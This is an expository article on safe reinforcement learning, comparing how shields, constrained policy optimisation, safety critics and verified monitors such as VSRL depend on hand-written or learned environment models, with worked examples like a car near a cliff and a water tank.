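# Handcrafted and learned environment models in safe reinforcement learning

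## What a safety method has to know about its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. On a real robot or vehicle some of the errors do lasting damage, and safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent such damage. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's goal as earning as much reward as possible while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

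### A car approaching a cliff

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) illustrates the basic terms with a toy problem. A car on a straight road that ends at a cliff should reach the edge as fast as it can without going over. The action is a number between −1 and 1, for braking or accelerating; the car cannot reverse. The agent observes the distance to the edge and the car's speed. Its reward rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the edge, and drops to −5 if the car goes over. At every step the controls may stick, with a probability of 10% in one version and 50% in another, and the car then repeats its previous action regardless of the agent's choice.

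The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$ and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything that bears on the next state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

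$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Distance and speed are not quite a full state for this car, because the controls can stick, so the next speed also depends on the previous action. If the agent has only a camera behind the windscreen instead of these two numbers, a single picture may show how far away the edge is, but it hardly shows the speed, and in fog it shows neither. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the state and it has to infer the rest from its earlier observations and actions.

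A violation is one time step in which the safety requirement fails to hold, here a step in which the car is over the edge. A policy that learns to stop perfectly after a thousand falls is safe after training but was far from safe during it. That may be fine in a simulator but is useless on a real road, so He and colleagues count violations in training separately from violations in tests.

### The 2021 claim, and four things people supply

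The work by He and colleagues started from the complaint that safety methods "often either require a handcrafted model of the environment" or need a fairly simple, low-dimensional environment, meaning one that a few numbers can describe. An environment model is any description that predicts what follows from an action, and it is handcrafted if people write it before the agent learns.

A shield is a component that checks each action the agent proposes against an environment model and a safety requirement, and replaces the actions that fail. Control engineers call this a safety filter. The environment model is usually an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety. He and colleagues, who were thinking mainly of shields, rank writing the abstraction among the slowest and most error-prone parts of the work.

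The second half of the complaint is about size. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains that computing a shield in advance requires analysing every action in every reachable state and storing the results. Dividing the car's distance and speed into a hundred steps each gives 10,000 states, few enough to analyse easily. But a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and there are far too many possible pictures to list.

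He and colleagues name exceptions to their claim, including safety critics, which use no environment model, and a shield that looks ahead by running the simulator's program. The claim, which they qualify with "often", therefore describes a tendency, and it is most convincing for methods with formal guarantees.

"Handcrafted model" also covers several things that a method may need separately:

| What people may supply | What it is | For the car |
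|---|---|---|
| State description | The quantities in which the method reasons | Distance, speed, previous action |
| Dynamics | The rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action | Equations for speed and distance, plus the chance that the controls stick |
| Safety labels | Signals that say whether a state is safe or unsafe | Unsafe once the car is past the edge |
| Backup policy | The policy that acts when a shield rejects an action | Full braking |

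A method can do without one kind of knowledge about its environment and still rely heavily on another. According to *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), some earlier approaches assumed a function that tells whether a given state is safe, others assumed knowledge of all the unsafe states, and others assumed a default controller known to be safe. The first two are safety labels and the third is a backup policy, and none of them is an equation of motion.

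A safety label can come from a sensor that reports a failure once it has happened, or from a function that can evaluate any state before the agent has visited it. The function is much harder to obtain. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out that a failure is usually easy to recognise after the fact (the robot has fallen, the hand has dropped the object), while a formal specification of the conditions that lead to it is hard to write. Their method learns its own abstraction, but it assumes that the environment reports at each time step whether a violation has occurred. They fairly call this a weaker assumption than a ready-made abstraction, although it still requires someone to build a detector for violations.

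For every case below, from a shield computed on a finite model to a robot filter that works from camera images, we ask who supplied the state description, the dynamics, the safety labels and the backup policy.

### Learning safety from a cost signal

Model-free reinforcement learning uses no environment model, handcrafted or learned, and adjusts the policy directly from experience. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), it generally needs only a reward function and a definition of the states and actions.

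To bring safety in, researchers mostly use the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function $C$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary process, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \le d.$$

If the cost is 1 when the car goes over, the attempt ends there, and $d = 0.01$, then the constraint allows a fall in one attempt out of a hundred, ignoring discounting. It tolerates some violations by design because it limits only the average cost. A requirement that must hold at every step is much harder to learn, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that many algorithms use an outside device such as a shield to enforce it. They also note that linear programming can solve the constrained problem exactly if the model is known and the states and actions are few, which are the same two conditions as in the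 2021 complaint. Without a model, the agent has to estimate $J_C$ by trial and error.

**Lagrangian penalties.** One common solution turns the constraint into a price. The agent maximises $R - \lambda C$ by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the algorithm adjusts the price $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

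Suppose the car falls in 31% of attempts, the limit is 1% and the step size $\alpha$ is 10. Then $\lambda$ rises by 3, and each fall reduces the agent's reward by three more units in the next round. When the car falls in fewer than 1% of attempts, the penalty decreases again.

One could also fix the penalty weight by hand, but Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found the results very sensitive to the choice. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe region. With a weight of 1 the robot committed far too many violations, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. An adjustable weight avoids the guesswork but lags behind changes in the agent's behavior. In the same task, the robot kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its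 violations rose faster than the weight could adjust. Only the policy reached once training has settled can be expected to respect the constraint.

**Constrained policy optimisation (CPO).** The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit too. From trials with the current policy $\pi_k$ it estimates how a small change would affect both reward and cost. Among the changes whose estimated cost stays below $d$, it takes the one that promises the most reward, provided that the new policy remains close to the old one. Closeness here means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most $\delta$. For an update that solves this problem exactly, they proved that

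$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy and then following the old one.

This guarantee is rather loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ is about 1,400, so the permitted excess can be much larger than the limit itself. The working algorithm also relies on approximations and samples, and it includes a recovery step for policies that have exceeded the limit. In experiments, though, costs stayed close to the limit on simulated bodies ranging from a point mass with nine state variables to a humanoid with 102. In most of the tests, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost, a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which almost cancelled the remaining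 approximation error.

**Safety critics.** Lagrangian penalties and CPO shape the policy between rounds of trials and do not check individual actions. A safety critic does. Srinivasan and colleagues define it as an estimate of the probability that the agent will fail later if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $I(s) = 1$ for a failed state and 0 otherwise, the critic has to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

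The agent then refuses actions whose value exceeds a threshold. The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ limits how far ahead the agent can detect danger. At a discount of 0.9, an action that leads to a certain fall five steps later has a value of 0.59, and one that leads to a certain fall twenty steps later has a value of only 0.12, so a threshold of 0.15 would allow the second action.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their critic to overestimate the danger of an action. If the critic rates a proposed action as too risky, the agent draws another from its policy, up to a hundred times. If none passes, the agent takes the one rated least risky. In five simulated robot tasks, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods.

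None of these methods needs an environment model, and their networks can take images as input. He and colleagues, for instance, trained CPO on 64-by-64 images as a baseline for their own method. But all of these methods need examples of failure. If the car has never gone over the edge, every recorded cost is zero, so the constraint in CPO never binds and the critic learns to predict zero everywhere. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent that learns purely online, with only a failure signal, must fail a few times. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot with a person standing by, and then transfer it to the real task. This helps, but people have to provide that training setting.

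### Why a model is attractive

The car can learn much of what it needs to know without danger, such as how its brakes respond on an empty stretch of road. If it also knows where the edge is, it can predict when it is too fast and too close to brake in time, even though it has never gone over. A safety critic combines motion and danger in a single number. If the requirement changes from "do not fall" to "stop a metre short", the critic has to be retrained, but the predictions of motion remain valid.

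With a correct handcrafted model, a shield can prevent violations from the first step of training and may also speed up learning. Schoellig and colleagues show this with a cart that has to balance a pole without leaving a permitted stretch of track. With a safety filter in place throughout training, the agent stayed within that stretch and reached high returns after fewer interactions than the agent without one. This is a single textbook example, but Könighofer and colleagues report the same result from several papers, at least where the safety requirement and the task are aligned.

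If nobody can write the environment model, the agent may be able to learn it. A world model is an environment model learned from experience, now usually by a neural network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its function. The model forms an internal state from the history of observations and actions. This state is typically a latent, a short list of numbers into which the network compresses that history. From the state and a candidate action, the model predicts what may come next, which can include the next observation, the reward and a safety cost. The agent can use these predictions to compare actions before it acts, or practise on imagined sequences instead of real ones. Engineers can also use the model's predictions to test a finished policy. A simulator written from physical equations can serve similar purposes, but its assumptions are explicit,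 whereas a learned model is limited by its data and its ability to generalise from them.

An agent that learns its environment model still has to experience some failures first. He and colleagues concede that their agent has to visit unsafe states in training to learn which ones are unsafe, unless pre-training is possible. The hope is that it will need fewer of these visits because it can rehearse the rest in its learned model.

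The field's classifications suggest that the trade-off between prior knowledge and guarantees has remained since 2021. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still treats constrained processes, CPO, shields and barrier functions under separate headings in its chapter on safety. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot policies inside a world model, sorts methods by whether they avoid violations before they occur and whether the safety signal is learned or handcrafted. The most useful overview here is a table by Schoellig and colleagues that lists the prior knowledge each family of methods requires beside the guarantees it can give. Gaussian processes, a statistical way of learning dynamics with error bars, require people to choose a prior and a noise model, and can deliver constraint satisfaction with a stated probability. For model-free reinforcement learning, the entry under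 guarantees is "none intrinsic". Model-based reinforcement learning requires just as little prior knowledge and gets its safety from additions such as barrier functions and safety filters. The column on prior knowledge mostly covers dynamics, though, and has no entry for who labels the unsafe states or what the robot does after a filter rejects an action.

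## A shield computed from a hand-built finite model

In the original form of shielding for reinforcement learning, people write both the safety requirement and an abstraction of the environment by hand. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield from these two inputs before training begins. If the abstraction allows everything the real environment can do, the agent never violates the requirement, during or after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

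### From a rule to a game

The running example is a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and should learn to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". So $G(\text{level} < 100)$ forbids the 100-litre tank to overflow, and

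$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more one-second steps. An algorithm translates such formulas into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the latest observation and action at each step. Its states record as much of the past as the rules need, such as how long ago the valve closed, and any breach leads to an error state.

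The abstraction is another automaton. It describes how the quantities that matter for safety, here the water level, can change. The designer knows that between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. Nobody knows how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, but the abstraction leaves energy out because it doesn't affect overflow.

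The guarantee requires this automaton to accept every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the real tank. It may also accept sequences that never occur. A designer who is unsure of the pump can therefore specify a wide range for the inflow and keep the guarantee, but the shield will be more cautious. If the true inflow ever falls outside that range, the proof no longer applies.

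The algorithm then combines the two automata into a two-player game. Each state of the game pairs one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks the next observation and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the play breaks a safety rule while the environment has kept to the abstraction. If the environment departs from the abstraction, the agent wins automatically, so the shield contains no plan for such events.

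The winning region $W$ is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the algorithm starts with all states that are not already lost. It removes every state in which the environment has some observation that leaves the agent without an action leading back into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In game state $g$ with observation $\ell$, the shield then allows

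$$\{a : \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next game state.

The game for the tank has 602 states, counting all errors as one state and all automatic wins as another. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, enough to reach the limit from 94 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it can lower the level by 3 litres.

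### The cliff car by hand

The car and the cliff make an even smaller game. Let the car have speed $v$ and $d$ free cells before the cliff. In each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves as many cells as its new speed. Under full braking it still covers

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells, so it can stop if $d$ is at least $v(v-1)/2$. These states form the winning region. At $v = 2$ and $d = 5$ the shield has three actions to check:

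| Action | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 4 | 0 | Allows |
| Hold speed | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allows |
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 | 3 | Blocks |

At $d = 6$, accelerating leaves three cells, which is exactly enough, and the shield allows it.

The algorithm works without the formula for the braking distance. It first removes the state with speed 2 and no free cells, because even braking moves the car one cell over the edge. In the next pass it removes the state with speed 3 and two free cells, because braking leads to the first removed state and every other action takes the car over the edge immediately. Accelerating from $v = 2$, $d = 5$ would lead to this second state, so the shield blocks that action three steps before the car would fall.

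### Before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose an action and replaces that action if it is unsafe. The agent can also propose several ranked actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn when the shield rejects an action. The agent can receive a penalty for the rejected action or the reward that the replacement earned. If it receives the replacement's reward, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy will stop proposing them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

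The shield can substitute any action that leads into the winning region, so the calculation produces the backup policy and nobody has to write it. People still supply the state description, the dynamics and the safety labels.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. Any unnecessary caution comes from a coarse abstraction, and a designer can reduce that caution only by finding out more about the environment.

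### Who wrote the abstractions

For their experiments the researchers wrote the abstractions themselves, for simulated tasks whose rules they knew:

| Task | What the shield takes into account | Where the knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in grids of 9×9 and 15×9 cells | Walls, bombs, a moving opponent | The exact map and rules of movement |
| Car driving around a block | Which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall | The car's coordinates and the position of the walls |
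| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Depth, oxygen, number of divers on board | The game's rules and the internal state of the simulator |
| Water tank | Water level, valve setting | Bounds on inflow and outflow |

Computing a shield took two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank. In the grids, only agents without a shield collected negative rewards. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. A crude abstraction was enough for the car because it can turn well within the 60-pixel margin. It moves 3 pixels and can turn by 7.5 degrees per step, so a right-angle turn takes twelve steps and carries it little more than 20 pixels towards the wall. In the tank, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

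*Seaquest* is the most informative of these tasks for the complaint about low-dimensional environments. The agent learned from colour images of the screen, and its shield enforced two rules: surface before the oxygen runs out, and do not surface without divers while oxygen remains. The agent broke neither rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. But the shield did not process images, because the researchers read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator. A classical shield can therefore be used with an agent that learns from high-dimensional observations, if someone can measure the few quantities that safety depends on.

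Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. They argue that this is unavoidable, since without one there is no way to know which actions to allow. That is a good argument for having a model, but it doesn't show that people have to write it.

### When no action is perfectly safe

Suppose the car's controls stick with a probability of 10% per step, as in the 2021 cliff problem. A conservative abstraction has to include the possibility that they stick at every step from now on. A car that accelerates once might then keep accelerating to the edge, so the shield would have to forbid a parked car from ever moving.

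Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2018, therefore ask how likely a violation is. For each action $a$ in state $s$, a program for model checking (the automatic analysis of a model against a formal requirement) computes $\text{val}_s(a)$, the probability of a violation if the agent takes $a$ and afterwards behaves as safely as it can. The shield allows $a$ if

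$$\delta \cdot \text{val}_s(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{val}_s(a').$$

At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions pass, and at $\delta = 0$ every action does.

Suppose the car with sticking controls is at speed 2 with six free cells, and its previous action was to hold its speed. The probability of a fall is 0.1% if it now brakes, 1% if it holds its speed, and 9.1% if it accelerates. With $\delta = 0.05$, the shield accepts any action with up to twenty times the lowest risk, so it allows the car to brake or hold its speed but not to accelerate.

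Jansen and colleagues tested the method on PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned part of the environment model by letting each ghost move in small mazes and counting which way it turned, depending on the player's rough distance and direction. The counts gave probabilities that they could transfer to any other maze. People supplied the map, the rules of movement, the division into zones such as "near" and "north", and the definition of being caught. A script then wrote the complete model in the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker.

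For a typical maze the full model would have about $10^{50}$ states, largely because every dot can be present or eaten. The dots affect the score but not the danger, and without them about $10^{12}$ states remain. This is still far too many to analyse at once, so the researchers made further cuts:

- The shield has a horizon of ten steps, meaning that it looks only ten steps ahead. Over an unlimited horizon the probability of being caught is often 1 anyway, and errors in the learned ghost behaviour add up.
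- The program evaluates each decision separately and includes only states within reach in ten steps. This leaves many models of roughly a million states each.
- It calculates the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results. This can understate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead towards another.
- It ignores ghosts that are too far away to reach the player within the horizon.
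- Where only a few places are critical, it computes the shield for those places alone.

Even so, the largest maze took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours on one processor core. The results cover 300 training games per maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without / with shield | Average score without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% / 84% | −360 / 535 |
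| 17×6 | 2 | 4% / 40% | −196 / 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% / 7% | −221 / −41 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% / 0% | −129 / 340 |

Jansen and colleagues attribute the low win rates with three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which they say is too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift that had to avoid other forklifts completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% with a shield that covered only the eight crossings nearest the exit. The learner in both tasks was simple and used a few hand-picked features, so a stronger agent might gain less from a shield.

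### A limit on the total risk

The $\delta$-shield evaluates each action separately and does not add up the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small example. An agent makes two choices, at each of which it can take an optional 10% risk, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one optional risk brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. With $\delta = 0.5$ the shield permits each optional risk, since neither quite doubles the risk that lies ahead. The agent can therefore exceed a 20% limit without the shield blocking any action.

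They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can solve this completely. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe door and a fatal door, and the limit on overall risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. When the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one, so it must either block a safe policy or let through an unsafe one. The same conflict arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, but not at zero, which is why the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues could have both properties.

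Heck and colleagues give up some permissiveness and keep the guarantee. Their shield starts with only the safest actions and adds choices that the agent has proposed, provided that the worst combination of everything on the list stays within the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, a reward-seeking agent failed with a probability of 47.9%, and a variant of the $\delta$-shield let all its actions through. The new shield held the failure rate at 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's actions, hardly more than the 77% under a classical shield. The gain was larger in a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, where the share of allowed actions rose from 21% to 54%. The models in these tests had between 15 and about 87,000 states, and Heck and colleagues assume that every transition probability is known.

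### Learning the probabilities but not the states

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues), also from 2026, drops that assumption. It estimates the probabilities from samples and builds the shield for the worst case consistent with the samples. Belardinelli, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2021 complaint about handcrafted models.

Their program tries every action in every state of the abstraction many times and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. If the car's controls stick in 10 of 100 trials, the 95% interval for that one probability is about 5% to 18%. If they stick in 1,000 of 10,000 trials, it narrows to about 9.4% to 10.6%. These intervals define a robust Markov decision process, in which an imaginary opponent may choose any probabilities within them. The shield has to keep the risk below the limit whatever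 the opponent chooses. The real risk therefore also stays below the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, and the designer sets the confidence that they do in advance.

This shield tracks how much risk the agent may still take. With each action, the agent decides how to divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. In the example with the two rooms, it would have to commit its whole allowance to one room before chance sends it to either. This gives the shield the information that the usual kind lacks, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, it admits every, or very nearly every, policy that is safe under the worst case.

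The experiments used an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield built on simple averages instead of intervals often missed the required level of safety when samples were few. The robust shields always met it, but earned less reward until the intervals had narrowed. In a version of PAC-MAN with unreliable controls, the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and three random seeds, too few to confirm a requirement such as 95% safety with any precision, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

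The method replaces only the numbers in the model, so people still have to define a finite set of abstract states and label the unsafe ones. In the PAC-MAN task, 28 free cells allow up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins, and the researchers removed the coins by hand to reach 4,624 states. The other abstractions had between 225 and 4,950 states, counting the memory that the safety rule needs. The program also needs a simulator in which it can try every action in every abstract state, including dangerous ones. Because no number of trials can prove that an event is impossible, someone must either state which transitions can occur or give a minimum probability for those that do.

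In the lecture summary *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (2026), Könighofer, who co-authored both the 2017 and the 2020 work, calls the availability of an accurate model shielding's "central assumption". She also mentions recent progress in learning discrete models. Some of the manual work is already automated for benchmarks. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that produces a PRISM model of a grid world with a single command, so the user need not write or even look at the model. In one test, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the shield keeps it at a distance from the lava that depends on the risk limit, 1% or 0.1%. This automation is possible because the environment is itself a program on a finite grid, and its programmers have already specified every cell and possible move.

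## Hand-written equations of motion behind a camera

The *Seaquest* shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, which is not possible with a real vehicle. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), that instead uses an object detector to read the positions of dangerous objects from the camera image. VSRL then checks each proposed action with a formula derived from equations of motion. The equations describe continuous movement, so nobody has to divide the world into a finite number of states.

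The agent learns from the whole image, using a standard model-free algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Only the safety check depends on the detected positions, so the detector can ignore anything that affects the reward but not safety, just as the water tank abstraction left out the heater's energy use.

### Positions from pixels

The detector is a small neural network. For each point on a coarse grid over the image, it estimates the probability that an object of a given kind is centred there. It reports an object wherever this probability has a local peak of at least 0.5.

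Hunt and colleagues trained the object detector with one picture of each dangerous object and one picture of the background. A program pasted the objects onto the background in random places, rotating or mirroring some of them, to produce as many labelled images as training needed. The agent therefore did not have to act in the environment or cause accidents to generate training data. But someone had to decide which objects were dangerous and provide a picture of each.

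### The braking condition

Suppose the cliff car is moving at speed $v$. Every $T$ seconds the agent picks an acceleration $a$, and the brakes can slow the car at a rate $B$. Let $d$ be the measured distance to the edge minus the largest possible perception error. If the edge appears to be 18.5 metres away and the detector can be wrong by half a metre, $d$ is 18 metres.

Before the agent can choose again, the car covers $vT + aT^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + aT$. It then needs another $(v+aT)^2/(2B)$ to stop. The action is safe if

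$$d > vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}.$$

Multiplying by $2B$ and collecting terms gives

$$2Bd > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv).$$

For full braking, $a = -B$, the last term disappears and leaves $2Bd > v^2$, which simply says that the car can still stop. The derivation assumes that the car is still moving forward at the end of the interval. This is always true if it accelerates, but gentle braking that stops it sooner needs a separate condition. (In the example that Hunt and colleagues print, the signs are inconsistent and the car starts beyond the obstacle. The version here measures the distance still ahead.)

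With $a = 2$ m/s², $T = 0.5$ s and $B = 5$ m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 5.25 metres during the interval and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the check allows it to accelerate if $d$ is more than 17.35 metres.

To prove such a check correct, Hunt and colleagues use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which software makes decisions at intervals and physical objects move continuously in between. The statement to prove has the form

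$$\text{init} \rightarrow [\{\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}\}^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

Here "ctrl" describes the actions the controller may choose, and "plant" contains the equations of motion. The statement means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then "safe" remains true however many times the controller chooses an action and the system then moves according to the equations.

A proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and still holds after every round. For the car, $2Bd > v^2$ is an invariant. It serves the same purpose as the winning region in a finite-state shield, but one inequality covers infinitely many states. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof. Engineers can then extract the run-time check, which Hunt and colleagues call a controller monitor, from the proved statement.

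### Four assumptions and two theorems

VSRL's guarantees depend on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every relevant object within a distance $\epsilon$ of its true position, and people know an upper limit on the number of objects.
2. The agent starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, at least one safe action remains available.
3. The equations of motion allow for every change in the objects' positions that can really happen.
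4. People supply an abstract model of safe control, for instance "brake if too close to a hazard, otherwise do anything", and it covers whatever the agent does.

Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". Several of the same researchers are less optimistic in a workshop paper, *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019). It lists three assumptions of formal verification that break down in real autonomous systems: the designer knows where all the relevant objects are, how every agent in the scene may behave, and which equations predict the effects of their actions accurately enough. VSRL relaxes the first assumption and keeps the other two.

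Even the first is a strong assumption. The margin $\epsilon$ covers an object that the detector places slightly wrong, but not one that it misses. If the detector gives a hazard a probability of 0.49, it does not appear in the list of positions, and the monitor treats the space as free. The detector also outputs only positions, so the speed in the braking condition has to come from another sensor or from comparing successive images.

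With VSRL, people still supply most of what a finite-state shield requires. They choose the hazardous objects, write the equations of motion and define which positions are unsafe. The backup policy needs little extra work because VSRL replaces a rejected action with one chosen at random from those that pass the safety check.

The first theorem is that if the four assumptions hold, every state the agent reaches is safe, from the first step of training. The theorem applies to the detected positions, so the real car is guaranteed to be safe only if the safety condition includes a margin for perception error, as $d$ does above.

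According to the second theorem, if a learning algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward in an environment, then with the check in place it converges to the safe policy with the highest reward. The proof treats the check as part of the environment, so choosing an unsafe action has the same effect as choosing a random safe one. A safe policy earns the same reward as before, and every other policy behaves like some safe policy in the original environment. The highest reward available is therefore the highest that any safe policy can earn. The theorem's practical use is limited because deep reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO generally come with no proof that they find the best policy.

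Hunt and colleagues choose the replacement at random because they expect the less predictable outcome to discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions. As with a post-posed shield, an agent that simply receives the replacement's reward may keep proposing them. In an earlier prototype, Fulton and colleagues found that penalties for rejected actions lowered performance and did not steer the agent away from unsafe states.

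### Results in four environments

The researchers compared VSRL with PPO alone in four simulated environments. The figures are medians of at least four training runs:

| Environment | Task | Unsafe actions in training, PPO / VSRL | Final reward, PPO / VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XO | Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 / 0 | 10.5 / 10.5 |
| Cruise control | Follow a car without hitting or losing it | 13,983 / 0 | 529 / 967 |
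| Goal finding | Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 / 0 | 0.233 / 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | Clean up messes and reach a goal among obstacles | 3,819 / 0 | −0.25 / −0.225 |

In XO, the detector located the agent and the circles but not the crosses, yet the agent still learned to collect the crosses from the image. In the pointmesses task, hitting an obstacle replaces it with new messes, which the agent can clean up for more reward. The check prevented the agent from causing damage to gain reward this way. Both methods learned the last two tasks poorly, so their similar rewards on those tasks are weak evidence that safety does not reduce reward.

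For every task except XO, Hunt and colleagues took the equations from published models that other researchers had already verified. The scenes were visually simple, and simulated objects can follow their equations exactly. The zeros in the table are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a vehicle whose equations are slightly wrong.

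### A valid proof and a crash

If the road is wet and the cliff car's brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the car needs 20.2 metres to stop from 11 m/s and should accelerate only if $d$ is more than 25.4 metres. The monitor still calculates with 5 m/s², so it allows the agent to accelerate when $d$ is 18 metres.

Half a second later the car is moving at 11 m/s with 12.75 metres left. The monitor now permits full braking, but the car still goes over the edge at about 6.7 m/s. If the car had braked with 18 metres left, it would have stopped after 16.7 metres, so the monitor approved the action that made the fall unavoidable.

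The proof is still valid for the model, but the third assumption is false for this car. Fulton and colleagues point out that the constraint in their own stop-sign example would likewise be wrong if the equations it is derived from did not capture how the car behaves.

If the designer assumed 3 m/s² from the beginning, the car would not be allowed to accelerate at 18 metres even on a dry road, where it would be safe. A worst-case figure also has to be low enough for every road the car will drive on. Researchers have tried three ways of keeping the written equations without relying on one fixed set of numbers.

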